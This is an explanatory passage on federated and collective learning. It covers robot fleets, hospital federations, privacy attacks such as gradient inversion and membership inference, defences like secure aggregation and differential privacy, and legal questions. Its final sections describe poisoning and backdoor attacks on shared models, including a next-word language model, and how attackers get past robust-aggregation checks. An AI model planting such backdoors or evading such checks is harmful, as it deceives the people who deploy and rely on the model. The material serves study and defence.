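Robots of the same make are nearly ideal for pooling data, because they differ little from one another, so $t^2$ is small, and each collects data slowly. In 2016 Levine and colleagues at Google had between 6 and 14 robot arms practise picking objects out of bins. The arms made about 800,000 attempts in two months, and a single network learned from all of them to predict whether a movement would end in a successful grasp. One arm would have needed at least a year to collect as much data. The arms' cameras sat at slightly different angles and their grippers wore down unevenly, but the network learned to handle these differences by training on data from all the arms.

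The fleets of 2026 kept learning while they worked. In the 96-robot experiment described earlier, the failure rate at packing phones fell to about a twelfth of its original level. The test robots had contributed no data, so their own practice can't explain the gain. Where fleets of eight did badly, the cause was probably the other term in the formula, since their robots were just as alike but had little experience even when it was pooled.

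Sharing is harder between robots with different bodies, because the same command moves a long arm and a short one differently. The Open X-Embodiment project of 2023 pooled recordings from 22 types of robot. In laboratories with little data of their own, a model trained on the whole collection succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the laboratory's own method. In laboratories with plenty of data, a model of the same size did no better with the extra recordings, and only a much larger model improved. A large enough model can apparently learn which recordings apply to which body instead of averaging over all of them. In a demonstration of its own product in September 2025, Google DeepMind showed Gemini Robotics 1.5 learning tasks on one robot and then carrying them out on others, including a humanoid.

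### Sparing others a dangerous lesson

Ordinary pooling makes an estimate more accurate, but when a lesson is dangerous to learn, the main benefit of sharing is that fewer machines have to learn it first-hand. Suppose each of 1,000 delivery robots comes to a certain kind of icy ramp about once every 100 days and falls the first time. If every robot learns alone, all 1,000 will eventually fall. If the first fall triggers a warning that reaches the others a day later, about ten more will fall in the meantime. If the warning takes an hour, the expected number of further falls is about 0.4.

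Soltoggio and colleagues list this among the advantages of collective learning because negative or dangerous experiences "need not be repeated", but they don't test the claim. Waymo unintentionally tested it by setting new limits after the San Antonio flood, and a car still got stuck in Atlanta a month later. A warning protects other machines only if they can recognise the danger when it comes in a slightly different form.

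The 96-robot experiment provides better measurements, but the failures it measured had minor consequences. Its shared model learned from robots that had succeeded at a similar moment, so the method wouldn't work for a danger that no machine in the fleet has yet survived.

The method of sharing matters too. Plain averaging would dilute a lesson that only one robot in 1,000 has learned. A shared list of hazards keeps the lesson at full strength, but it does the same for a false alarm. If a robot slips because of a worn wheel and reports the ramp as dangerous, all 1,000 will start to avoid a safe ramp and stop collecting the evidence that could correct the mistake. The next fall will correct a false report that a ramp is safe, but a false warning will remain until somebody deliberately sends a machine back, ideally one that can fall without hurting anyone.

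### Learning from peers instead of labels

Most of the hospital models needed labels, such as a record of who died or an expert's outline of a tumour. Labels are expensive, and a machine in a remote place may have nobody to supply them. Tarale, Rietman and Siegelmann (2025), in *Distributed Multi-Agent Lifelong Learning*, had agents query one another instead. Each agent sends its peers only the images it can't yet classify and learns from their replies, so it sends fewer queries over time.

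One danger is that an agent learns from another agent's wrong answer, so the system filters answers twice. An agent replies only if it is highly confident, and the agent that asked then accepts only some of the replies. Compared with a standard confidence measure, the one that Tarale and colleagues designed cut communication by 18% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and by 6% on a second image collection. The filter on the receiving side raised the proportion of accepted answers that were correct by 52% on CIFAR-100 and by 26% on the second collection. These are relative increases, so 52% could mean a rise from 50% to 76% or from 20% to about 30%.

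An agent also keeps some earlier examples and rehearses them alongside new ones so that it doesn't forget. A better rule for choosing which examples to keep improved classification by 44% and 27% on the two collections. With these methods, an agent taught by its peers could do better than one that learned alone from correct labels, which is surprising because peers are sometimes wrong. The group may still need some labels, because a peer can answer correctly only if it has learned the category from somewhere.

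Asking several peers helps most when they make different mistakes. If each of three peers is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If all three learned from the same source and make the same errors, the majority is still right only 80% of the time, and their agreement makes the wrong answers look more trustworthy.

### Why few systems reach daily use

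Most medical federations have not gone beyond published research. Teo, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Federated machine learning in healthcare*, reviewed 612 studies and found that only 5.2%, about 32, involved real-life use. No regulator had approved EXAM when Dayan and colleagues published, and they restricted it to research. The review *Application of deep learning in prognostic prediction of non-small cell lung cancer* (2026) describes federated learning for this purpose as still in "an early exploratory phase" and gives the example of a model built on data from 926 patients at four centres.

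Adoption outside medicine was at a similar stage in early 2023. Shteyn and colleagues cited a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that mainstream adoption was another five to ten years away.

Most of the obstacles to federated learning between organisations are ones that researchers don't work on. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who had worked on such projects and compared the problems they raised with those in the 200 most cited papers on the subject. The papers concentrate on communication overhead and on differences between participants' data. Few interviewees saw communication as a major problem. They talked instead about managers who had never heard of the method, the cost of replacing systems that already worked, and the need for lawyers at each organisation to agree.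 Some companies still kept their data in Excel sheets. Others first had to work out that one company's "address" was another's "location".

Clients tend to ask for proof that the shared model will match one trained on pooled data. This can be impossible to provide, because the rules that forbid pooling the data also prevent the comparison. One researcher thought a finance project had failed because the researchers wanted it more than the company did. Projects that began with an urgent need for data did better, and the pandemic led to several such projects in healthcare.

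Federated learning between organisations can reach production. Kuo and colleagues list 11 of their 21 interviewees as working on production systems, but they had looked for people with deployment experience, so the proportion elsewhere is surely lower. All the projects relied on legal contracts, and every deployment had a single trusted coordinator. These arrangements are very different from the self-organising collective that Soltoggio and colleagues imagine.

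Many hospitals are moving away from shared models. *Exploring the limits of localization* (2026) describes a shift towards models that each health system trains on its own patients' data, made easier by retraining tools inside electronic health records and encouraged by fear of ransomware attacks. It also warns that such models can be worse where local data are scarce or too uniform, the conditions in which the Brazilian hospitals gained most from sharing.

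### Who gains least

Participants with plenty of data have the least to gain from sharing. Several people Kuo and colleagues interviewed reported complaints that members with little data benefit unfairly. One remedy is to require every member to contribute a similar amount. This may keep the large members content, but it excludes the small hospitals that gain the most from pooling.

A small participant that is also unusual can do worse still, because it has little influence on what the shared model learns. In EXAM, each institution's weight depended on the size of its dataset. The study's supplementary tables list 2,994 cases at the largest institution and 24 at the smallest. The three largest held 53% of all cases, and the smallest held 0.15%. The smallest institution got an excellent model in return for very little data if its patients resembled everyone else's, but if they didn't, its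 24 cases were too few to influence the shared model much or to train a good one alone.

In some fields, nearly every participant's data is unusual. For example, which antibiotics still work against an infection depends on local bacteria and on what local doctors have prescribed. *Data heterogeneity and algorithmic bias in AI-based antimicrobial resistance prediction* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that models trained mainly in the hospitals of a few rich countries are unlikely to work well in poorer ones, and that local models may be better. A clinic with few records then has to collect more, or look for partners whose patients carry similar bacteria.

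## What shared updates reveal about people, and how they are protected

The hospitals and phones described so far kept their records and sent only updates. But an update is computed from those records, and in the simplest case anyone who receives one can recover the data by division.

Consider a small network that takes in a person's record as a list of numbers, $x$. Each unit in its first layer multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds a constant called the bias, and passes on the result if it is positive. Let $g$ stand for how quickly the model's error changes as the unit's output changes. If the unit is active, its gradients are

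$$\nabla_w = g\,x \qquad \nabla_b = g$$

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient cancels $g$ and gives $x$ exactly. For example, if the weight gradient is (0.6, −0.3, 1.2) and the bias gradient is 0.3, the record was (2, −1, 4). The attacker does not need to know anything about the person beforehand.

### Reconstruction from larger batches

Participants normally train on a batch of records and send the average gradient, which makes the division less useful. Suppose a second record, (6, 3, 0), activates the same unit with $g = 0.1$. The weight gradients add up to (1.2, 0, 1.2) and the bias gradients to 0.4, so the division gives (3, 0, 3), a mixture of three parts of the first record to one part of the second. Averaging gives the same result, since it halves both sums. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls untangling such mixtures the central challenge for attacks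 of this kind.

Attackers can also work by trial and error, a method that Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2019. The attacker starts with random noise in place of the data, computes the gradient that this noise would produce, and compares it with the gradient the participant sent. The attacker then adjusts the noise to make the two more alike, and repeats this thousands of times. If $x^*$ is the true data and $d$ measures the difference between two gradients, the attacker looks for

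$$\arg\min_x \; d\left(\nabla F(x), \nabla F(x^*)\right)$$

Reconstructing a participant's images requires only the model and that participant's update, so a server operator who follows all the rules can do it in private. It works best on small batches. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of privacy attacks and defences, explains that every extra image adds unknowns, and that the gradient is the same whatever order the images come in, so many answers fit equally well. Federated averaging makes reconstruction harder still, because the attacker never sees the model's states between local steps. One well-known attack on federated averaging succeeded only with up to eight small images per participant. Attackers often guide the reconstruction with assumptions about what images look like, which can add details that are typical of the category but were never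 in the actual picture.

Early demonstrations of gradient inversion often used simple networks. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested it on modern image models under conditions that favoured the attacker, with one image per update, one training step and known labels. Of five modern classifiers at their normal resolution, the attack recovered a partly recognisable picture from only one, Swin-T. Adding a second image to the batch reduced that picture to noise.

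Small design choices greatly affected how much a network leaked. An older network, ResNet-18, leaked recognisable content from batches of 16 small images when its layers applied their operations in one order, but nothing meaningful in another order. Three object detectors resisted such leaks under normal training. One of them, YOLOv8-nano, revealed faint shapes when trained with fixed normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals using stored averages instead of the current image's own.

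An attack can fail because it is weak, so Valadi and colleagues also tested whether the gradient could guide a search towards the true image. They moved in small steps from noise to the image, and at each step compared a move towards the image with ten random moves of the same size. For YOLOv8-nano under normal training, in 97% of comparisons at least one random move improved the gradient match more than the move towards the image did, so a search that starts from noise has little to guide it.

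These results are reassuring for large image models, but each setting had only one target image, and the attacker had no image generator trained on similar pictures. Such a generator can make attacks much stronger. The small, low-resolution networks common in medical imaging also resemble the ones that leaked. Several of the researchers work at Scaleout Systems, which sells federated learning software, although they published their code and state the limits themselves.

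Shared updates can also reveal text. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have extended reconstruction to language models, large batches and leakage that builds up over several rounds. Zhao and colleagues note that an update sent after every batch can show which words the batch contained, as in the word-count model mentioned earlier.

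### When the server's operator cheats

In the attacks described so far, the operator sends everyone the real model. A dishonest operator can instead send a model whose parameters are chosen to keep people's records apart.

Suppose every unit in the first layer responds only to age, each with a different threshold. One unit is active for everyone over 40, and the next for everyone over 45. Subtracting the second unit's gradients from the first's cancels the contributions of everyone over 45. If only one person in the batch is between 41 and 45, the remainder comes from that person alone, and the division from the start of this section recovers their whole record, including the fields unrelated to age.

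The attack by Diana and colleagues works the same way, but uses a random mixture of all the fields instead of age. The subtraction works only if each record affects neighbouring units in a known proportion, so the operator sets the parameters of the later layers to ensure this. Over successive rounds, the operator divides the intervals that contain records into narrower ones and ignores the empty intervals.

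The new part of the attack tests whether an interval contains one record or several. The operator changes the last layer at random between rounds, which changes how strongly each record counts. The numbers produced by a single record all grow or shrink by the same factor, so a change in their proportions means the interval contains more than one record.

In the main experiment, a participant held 2,048 records from a dataset on Americans' incomes. The attack recovered all of them in 11 rounds, confirmed them in the twelfth and produced no false ones. An earlier attack took 20 rounds. After four, it had nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, and the attacker could not tell them apart. Being able to confirm records matters more for tables than for photographs, because a false income record looks like any other, while a badly reconstructed face looks wrong.

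The conditions were favourable because the model was a small network with 1,000 units in its first layer, and the participant trained on the same full dataset each round and accepted whatever parameters it received. Diana and colleagues leave a systematic test against privacy defences to future work. Still, small networks like this are common for tabular data, which is what hospitals and banks mostly have.

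Averaging over several local steps does not reliably prevent such attacks. Zhao and colleagues describe one, LOKI, that recovered 55 of 64 images in high quality after eight local steps. LOKI requires changes to the model that participants might notice, but researchers disagree about how much protection this gives. Valadi and colleagues treat manipulation as a separate threat because participants can detect it by inspecting the model or its gradients. Zhao and colleagues doubt that phones have enough computing power for such inspections. Diana and colleagues designed their attack to look less suspicious by using realistic-looking parameters that can change every round.

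Another participant can also attack without seeing anyone else's update. The attacker uses the shared model to train an image generator, deliberately mislabels the generated images, and trains its copy of the model on them before sending an update. This makes the other participants' training reveal more about the category the attacker is targeting. The generator then produces a typical example of that category rather than an actual training image. This hardly matters if the category is "cat", but if each category is one person's face, the generated image shows roughly what that person looks like.

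### Testing whether someone's data were used

In a membership inference attack, an attacker who already has a person's record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. If a model that predicts how a cancer develops was trained only on cancer patients, confirming that the person's record was used reveals their diagnosis.

Models usually make smaller errors on data they have trained on. In the simplest test, the attacker runs the record through the model and guesses that it was in the training data if the error is below some threshold. The attacker needs only the finished model, so the test works even if nobody intercepts an update.

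Someone who has a participant's update can better test whether a particular record was in the training data. The test works because the gradients of different records are almost at right angles in a very large network. Suppose an update is the sum of three such gradients with lengths 3, 4 and 12. By Pythagoras, its squared length is 9 + 16 + 144 = 169. Subtracting the gradient of length 3 reduces this to 160, while subtracting a gradient of the same length from a record that wasn't in the data increases it to 178. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a way to test membership without access to the private training data.

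In a more aggressive test, the attacker adjusts the shared parameters to increase the model's error on the target record. If a participant holds that record, its training sharply reduces the error again. Either the operator or another participant can run this test.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of these tests, because a test can be close to guesswork for most people and still identify a few with unusual records. Researchers therefore often measure how many members a test identifies while raising very few false alarms. Suppose it identifies 1 in 100 members and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 non-members. If half of the candidates are members, a positive result is correct about ten times out of eleven. If only 1 candidate in 1,000 is a member, it is correct about 1% of the time. An insurer screening the whole population would therefore learn very little from such a test, but someone who already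 suspects that a neighbour took part could learn a lot.

### Hiding single updates in a sum

Secure aggregation hides each participant's update in the total that averaging needs. Suppose three phones want to send 5, 7 and 9. Each pair first agrees on a secret number, called a mask, which one phone adds and the other subtracts:

| Phone | True value | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 1 (with B) + 1 (with C) | 7 |
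| B | 7 | − 1 (with A) + 3 (with C) | 9 |
| C | 9 | − 1 (with A) − 3 (with B) | 5 |

Both sets of values add up to 21 because every mask is added once and subtracted once. Real systems use large random masks and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so no one can learn anything about the true value from the masked value alone. For a weighted average, each phone multiplies its update by its number of examples before masking it.

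Phones often lose their connection halfway through. If C drops out after the masks are set, the values sent by A and B add up to 16 instead of their true total of 12, because they still include the masks shared with C. To prepare for this, every phone splits its secret key into shares and gives them to the others. The server can then collect enough shares to reconstruct C's masks and remove them.

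This creates another risk, because C may only be slow. If its upload arrives after the server has reconstructed C's masks, the server could read the upload. Each phone therefore adds one more mask of its own and gives the others shares of it. For any phone, the others give the server the shares to remove either its pair masks or its own mask, but never both. Zhao and colleagues note that the original method's overhead grows with the square of the number of participants. Newer versions link each phone to only some of the others, or organise the phones into groups.

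The total is still visible, and the protection it gives depends on how many participants' updates it combines. If there are only two hospitals, each can subtract its own update from the total to find the other's. An operator that controls 999 of 1,000 supposed phones can find the one real user's update in the same way.

A dishonest operator has other ways around it. It can send everyone except the target a model whose units are all switched off. Their gradients are then zero, so the total equals the target's update. Phones could detect this trick by checking that they all received the same model. An operator can also compare totals from different rounds. If A, B and C give a total of 21 in one round, and A and B give 12 in the next, C's value was 9, provided that nobody's update changed. A cheating operator can make the updates less likely to change by sending the same model each time. When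 the server follows the rules, comparing rounds is less reliable, and it starts to fail when participants do many local passes over their data.

Homomorphic encryption goes further by letting the server add up updates while they remain encrypted, and only the participants can decrypt the total. The encrypted messages are large and slow to compute, so the method suits a few hospitals better than a million phones. Neither method changes what the final model has learned, and both stop the server from spotting a faulty or malicious update.

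### Limiting what one person can change

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the result itself. Let $D$ be a dataset and $D'$ the same dataset without one person's data. A training method $M$, which includes some randomness, has $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of possible results $S$,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

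The same must hold with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. The parameter $\varepsilon$ limits how much more likely one person's data can make any result, and $\delta$ allows a tiny exception. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a result can become at most about 2.7 times as likely. If an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that someone took part, seeing the model can then raise this to at most about 73%, ignoring $\delta$, however clever the attack and whatever else the attacker knows.

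Federated learning commonly protects people by clipping updates and adding noise. Clipping shortens any update that exceeds a chosen length. If the limit is 1, an update of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). No phone can then move the total by more than 1. The server adds enough random noise to hide a change of that size.

The noise needed for a given level of protection depends on the clipping limit, not on the number of phones, so it distorts the average less in a large group. If the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 5, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.05 with 100 phones and 0.0005 with 10,000. Noise therefore affects small federations most, which reverses the pattern in the last section, where small participants gained most from pooling.

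Every round uses up some privacy. Simply adding up the $\varepsilon$ of each round would often give an enormous and meaningless total, but more careful accounting proves much smaller values for the same training. Zhao and colleagues report the accuracy cost in a well-known early experiment, in which a small network sorted photographs into ten categories. The last column is calculated from the definition, with $\delta$ ignored:

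| $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy | Highest certainty an attacker can reach from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 86% | No limit |
| 8 | 73% | 99.97% |
| 4 | 70% | 98% |
| 2 | 67% | 88% |

Most of the accuracy loss already occurs at the weakest privacy guarantee, $\varepsilon = 8$, where the model loses 13 points. At that setting, the formal limit still allows an attacker to be nearly certain whether a person's data was used in training. Zhao and colleagues note that values this large can still weaken known membership tests in practice. Such values guarantee little against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

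The guarantee also depends on what counts as "one person's data". For phones, it usually covers everything a user has contributed. A hospital can instead protect individual patients by clipping each one's gradient separately. In a federation of five hospitals, the noise needed to hide a whole hospital's participation would obscure most of what the federation learned.

Differential privacy doesn't hide facts about groups. If a model learns that a certain drug causes headaches, people who take it may lose some privacy whether or not they contributed data. The attack with an image generator can likewise still work despite noise that protects single records, because it targets what the records in a category have in common. Differential privacy also limits how much one person can change the model, so it weakens rare lessons along with rare mistakes, as averaging already does.

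### Gboard

Google uses these methods in its Gboard keyboard. In 2023 Xu, Zhang and colleagues at Google described more than twenty of the keyboard's language models in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*. They wrote that all of Gboard's neural networks for predicting the next word now had differential privacy guarantees, and that Google would require these guarantees for future launches. In 2024 Google reported on its research blog that it had more than 30 such models, with $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69 and $\delta$ of one in ten billion.

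That range is very wide. An attacker who starts out 50% certain of a guess can reach at most 73% certainty under the strongest guarantee, but up to 99.9999% under the weakest. The weakest guarantee is therefore useful only if real attacks fall well short of that limit, which cannot be determined from the guarantee itself. The guarantees do cover a user's whole contribution, which is harder to achieve than protecting single messages.

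Xu and colleagues describe the models' usefulness as high. They first trained the models on public text, which left less to learn from the private data, and they limited how often a phone could take part. The large number of phones also helped, as explained above. The 19-point loss in the photograph experiment at $\varepsilon = 2$ is therefore a poor guide to how much privacy protection would reduce the usefulness of a model for a keyboard with a huge number of users, though it may be a better guide for a small group of clinics.

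Only two of the models described in 2023 also used secure aggregation. For the others, people had to trust Google's servers to handle individual updates properly and to add the noise. Phones could add the noise themselves, but if each phone adds enough to protect its own update, the noise in the average falls only with the square root of the number of phones. With 10,000 phones, it is 100 times as large as when the server adds it once. Combining noise added on phones with secure aggregation avoids most of this extra noise. Each phone adds a small share, and secure aggregation ensures that the server can recover only the total, which contains enough noise. Zhao and colleagues recommend using both, but warn that even this may fail if an attacker controls most of the participants.

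### Protected hardware and outside checks

Another solution is to make the server provide evidence of which program it is running. Some processors have a protected mode, called a trusted execution environment, that isolates a program and encrypts its memory so that the machine's owner can't read it. The processor also signs a fingerprint of the program. A phone can check the signature, compare the fingerprint with a public list of approved programs, and encrypt its data so that only an approved program can read it. If the source code is public, outsiders can compile it and check that the fingerprint matches.

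Google described such a system for Gboard in the 2025 research blog post *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*. It finds words that many people type but the keyboard's dictionary lacks. Later that year, Google described a similar system for its Recorder app, in which a language model inside the protected hardware sorts transcripts by topic and only noisy totals come out.

This changes what the company promises, because users' data now leave the phone in encrypted form and privacy depends on which program can decrypt them. The server can do more complicated work than adding up numbers, and can add the noise once instead of on every phone. But a single hardware failure could expose a lot of raw data.

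*TEE.fail*, published in October 2025 by a group that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, describes an attack that uses a device placed between a processor and its memory chips. The parts cost less than $1,000, and the researchers used the device to extract secret signing keys from Intel's protected hardware. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look protected. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so it is hard for strangers to carry out but not for the company that owns the data centre.

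A correct fingerprint also shows only which program is running, and that program may have a bug or add too little noise. Auditors can look for such errors by putting only some of their test records in the training data, then guessing from the finished model which ones went in. If they guess right more often than the stated $\varepsilon$ allows, the guarantee is false, but passing this test doesn't prove that it's true. Early audits had to repeat the training many times. According to Zhao and colleagues, newer methods need only one or two runs, which makes auditing a large model more realistic.

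### When an update counts as personal data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information in any form, including a list of parameters, is personal data if it relates to someone who can be identified by means reasonably likely to be used. The law also applies to training that takes place entirely on a phone, because using personal data to compute an update counts as processing.

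In their joint *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025), the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, support the method because it moves less data and leaves each organisation in control of its own. But they say that nobody should assume the exchanged updates or the finished model are anonymous, and that each case needs a technical and legal analysis.

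Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells organisations to consider what an attacker could learn from gradients, from one participant's update, from changes in the model over time, or by manipulating the model. Its advice appears in a guest post for the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024). Organisations should also consider whether a determined person without special access could identify anyone at each stage. If there is a risk, they should combine federated learning with other protections. The ICO accepts that differential privacy can make results anonymous if enough noise is added, but warns organisations not to assume that it will.

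For finished models, the main European guidance is Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities. The opinion treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, directly or through queries, is insignificant. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's Guidance on AI Models and Data Protection* includes differential privacy during training among the measures organisations should consider. The opinion doesn't specify a value of $\varepsilon$ that would be enough.

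Whether data counts as personal can also depend on who holds it. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, that data with names replaced by codes may be personal for an organisation that can reverse the codes and not for a recipient that cannot. By that reasoning, an update from one phone is likely to be personal data for a server that can link it to an account and reconstruct some of its contents. A properly masked update may not be personal data if the operator has no realistic way to remove the mask. A total over 10,000 phones is more likely to count as anonymous than a total over three. The court did not test this reasoning on federated learning in that case.

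In a Swedish pilot project, two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy authority, IMY, concluded in 2023 that the local models' parameters might contain sensitive information that the other participant could reconstruct, though not easily. Valadi and colleagues report that the project was not extended, and present it as a promising project ended by an uncertain risk. Their results suggest that many reconstruction attacks are harder than they look. However, IMY's concern was reasonable, because the pilot used tables rather than images, and with only two participants, secure aggregation could not have hidden either one's update from the other. Swedish policy has since become more favourable, and a government inquiry in 2026 described federated learning as a way to share data responsibly if organisations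 assess the risks properly.

### Who is responsible

The GDPR puts most of the responsibility on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process personal data. A company that designs a keyboard, chooses what it learns and sends the training program to phones is normally the controller, even if it never sees what anyone types. The Court of Justice held in 2018 that an organisation can share responsibility for processing without having access to the data.

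Hospitals that jointly decide what to train and how are likely to be joint controllers. They must agree on who does what, such as who informs patients and who responds to a leak, but patients can exercise their rights against any of them. A company that only runs the server on the hospitals' instructions is usually a processor, which has narrower duties. If it starts using the updates to improve its own products, it becomes a controller for that use.

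A controller also needs a legal basis for the training. One option is legitimate interest, and the law firm CMS notes that the EDPB's opinion contains a three-stage test for it. The controller must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and not override the rights of the people concerned. Federated learning can help with the last two stages, because a controller that could train without collecting raw data will struggle to show that it needs to collect them.

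Peer-to-peer learning makes responsibility harder to assign. Without a server, there may be no single organisation that chose the participants, knows who received which update or can answer a patient's questions. Participants can assign responsibility in a contract before they start, as the hospital and company projects in the previous section did. When machines find one another and exchange knowledge on request, there is nobody to sign a contract, so responsibility is likely to fall on whoever designed or deployed them.

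## How one faulty or hostile participant affects everyone

Secure aggregation and differential privacy protect participants from a server that tries to inspect their data, but not from each other. Every participant receives the merged model, so a bad update from one phone or hospital changes the model on all of them in the next round.

### Mistakes, sabotage and backdoors

Some bad updates are honest mistakes. If one hospital records temperatures in Fahrenheit while the rest use Celsius, its healthy patients will have readings around 98.6, an impossible body temperature in Celsius. A failing sensor or a careless labeller can do similar damage. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues also discuss free riders, who take the shared model without contributing any data. If half the participants return the model unchanged, an unweighted average moves only half as far in each round.

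Poisoning is deliberate, and one kind makes the model slightly worse at everything, which might suit a competitor. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) points out that a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never find out that it could have reached 85%. The paper also notes that a server checking for bad updates can't distinguish this kind of poisoning from an accidental fault, so the same defences have to deal with both.

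Another kind of attack plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car that reads road signs correctly but mistakes one particular advertisement for a stop sign. An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal the backdoor unless it includes that advertisement.

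### Defences and what they assume

Suppose 100 participants each send a change to one parameter. Ninety-nine send 0.1 and one sends 90.1. The changes add up to 100, so the average is 1.0, ten times the change each honest participant sent. A single participant can move a plain average to any value by sending a large enough number. The attacker in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' study did this with every parameter at once, scaling up its update until the average was close to its own model.

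Clipping, described in the previous section as a privacy measure, is also the easiest defence against poisoning. With a limit of 1 on the size of each update, the hostile 90.1 becomes 1 and the average falls to 0.109. Clipping relies on harmful updates being unusually large, and it reduces the harm without removing it. Ten attackers who each send exactly 1 would still raise the average to 0.19.

The server can also sort the 100 values and take the median, which is 0.1. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives 0.1 here too. The server repeats the chosen calculation for every parameter. The median needs an honest majority, and the trimmed mean works best if the server drops at least as many values from each end as there are attackers. Both methods also depend on honest values being close together.

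Other defences accept or reject whole updates. Krum, a well-known example, assumes that at most $m$ of the $n$ participants are hostile. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the $n - m - 2$ nearest other updates, then keeps only the update with the smallest total. A variant called Multi-Krum repeats the selection and averages the chosen updates. Both methods assume that honest updates lie closer to each other than hostile ones do.

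Finally, the server can test each update on a copy of the model, using data it trusts, and reject the update if the error rises. The test data must represent all the participants, and a server that never sees their data may not have any that do. Testing also does little against backdoors, because a backdoored model can do its normal job as well as before. Bagdasaryan and colleagues designed one version of their attack to get past checks on accuracy.

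### When honest participants look hostile

Most of these rules treat unusual updates as suspicious, but honest participants can also send unusual updates when their data differ from everyone else's. Suppose training on 90 phones leaves a parameter unchanged, so they send 0, while ten phones whose owners speak another dialect all send 1. The plain average is 0.1, so the minority has some influence. The median is 0, and so is a trimmed mean that drops ten values from each end, so under either rule the ten honest users have no influence on that parameter.

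Differences between honest participants also give attackers room to hide. Suppose five honest participants send −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and two attackers both send 3. The honest average is 0. Krum compares each value with its three nearest neighbours and picks 3, because the two attackers agree perfectly and have honest values close by on either side. The results are:

| Rule | Result (honest average is 0) |
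|---|---|
| Clipping to size 1 | 0.29 |
| Plain average | 0.86 |
| Trimmed mean, two dropped from each end | 1.67 |
| Median | 2 |
| Krum | 3 |

Three of the four defences do worse than no defence. Something similar can happen with real models. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the Krum defence made their attack stronger.

A defence can also be costly when nobody attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared several rules on a model that sorts photographs into ten categories, with the photographs spread unevenly over 1,000 simulated devices:

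| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6% |
| Clipping | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% |
| Median | 84.2% |
| Krum | 46.9% |

Krum does so badly because it keeps only one device's update per round, and each device had only about 50 photographs. Clipping never rejects a participant's update, so unusual participants keep some influence. It also takes only slightly more computation than averaging, whereas Krum and Multi-Krum have to compare every pair of updates.

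### How many participants are hostile?

In an early experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, one attacker whom the server selected for a single round gave the shared model a backdoor that worked 100% of the time. In another, 80,000 participants trained a model to predict the next word, and eight attackers who edited their updates directly made a backdoor work half the time. It took 400 attackers to achieve the same effect when they could only tamper with their training data.

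Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that research on poisoning usually assumes far too many attackers. Studies of accuracy-lowering attacks commonly assumed that the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of participants. Gboard, Google's keyboard app, had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control 250 million phones to reach even 25%. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and break into their software, but would then have to avoid malware detection and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Anyone able to do this at scale could make money more easily by stealing passwords.

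One study assumed that attackers could tamper with the data on at most 0.1% of devices, or with the updates of at most 0.01%. In its largest experiment, the server picked 50 of 34,000 devices in each of 500 rounds. If 0.01% of devices were hostile, the server would pick one only two or three times during training, and the honest rounds in between can repair much of the damage.

Shejwalkar and colleagues report in their introduction that, with plain averaging, tampering with data at the 0.1% level reduced accuracy by 0.1 to 2 points on three tasks. Tampering with updates at the 0.01% level reduced it by 3.7 points on photographs, 9 on shopping records and 10 on handwritten characters. Their results section gives different figures for the characters, about 5 points for tampering with data and 2 for tampering with updates, without explaining the difference. They conclude that even plain averaging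 is "highly robust". That description is too generous, given the 9-point loss on shopping records.

The paper's case for simple defences is much stronger. With clipping, trimmed mean or Multi-Krum, the loss was at most about one point at these levels, and it stayed below one point in most settings even when 1% of devices were hostile. When the strongest attacks ran for 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of devices sending edited updates, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum were unaffected, and the loss with clipping was less than 5 points.

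Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which runs Gboard, so the company had an interest in the answer. A larger limitation is that Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only attacks that lower overall accuracy. They accept in an appendix that mislabelled data can plant a backdoor despite the best defences. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' eight attackers among 80,000 participants make up 0.01%, the same share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to. Simple defences appear to be enough to keep a model with very many participants accurate, but an accurate model may still have a backdoor.

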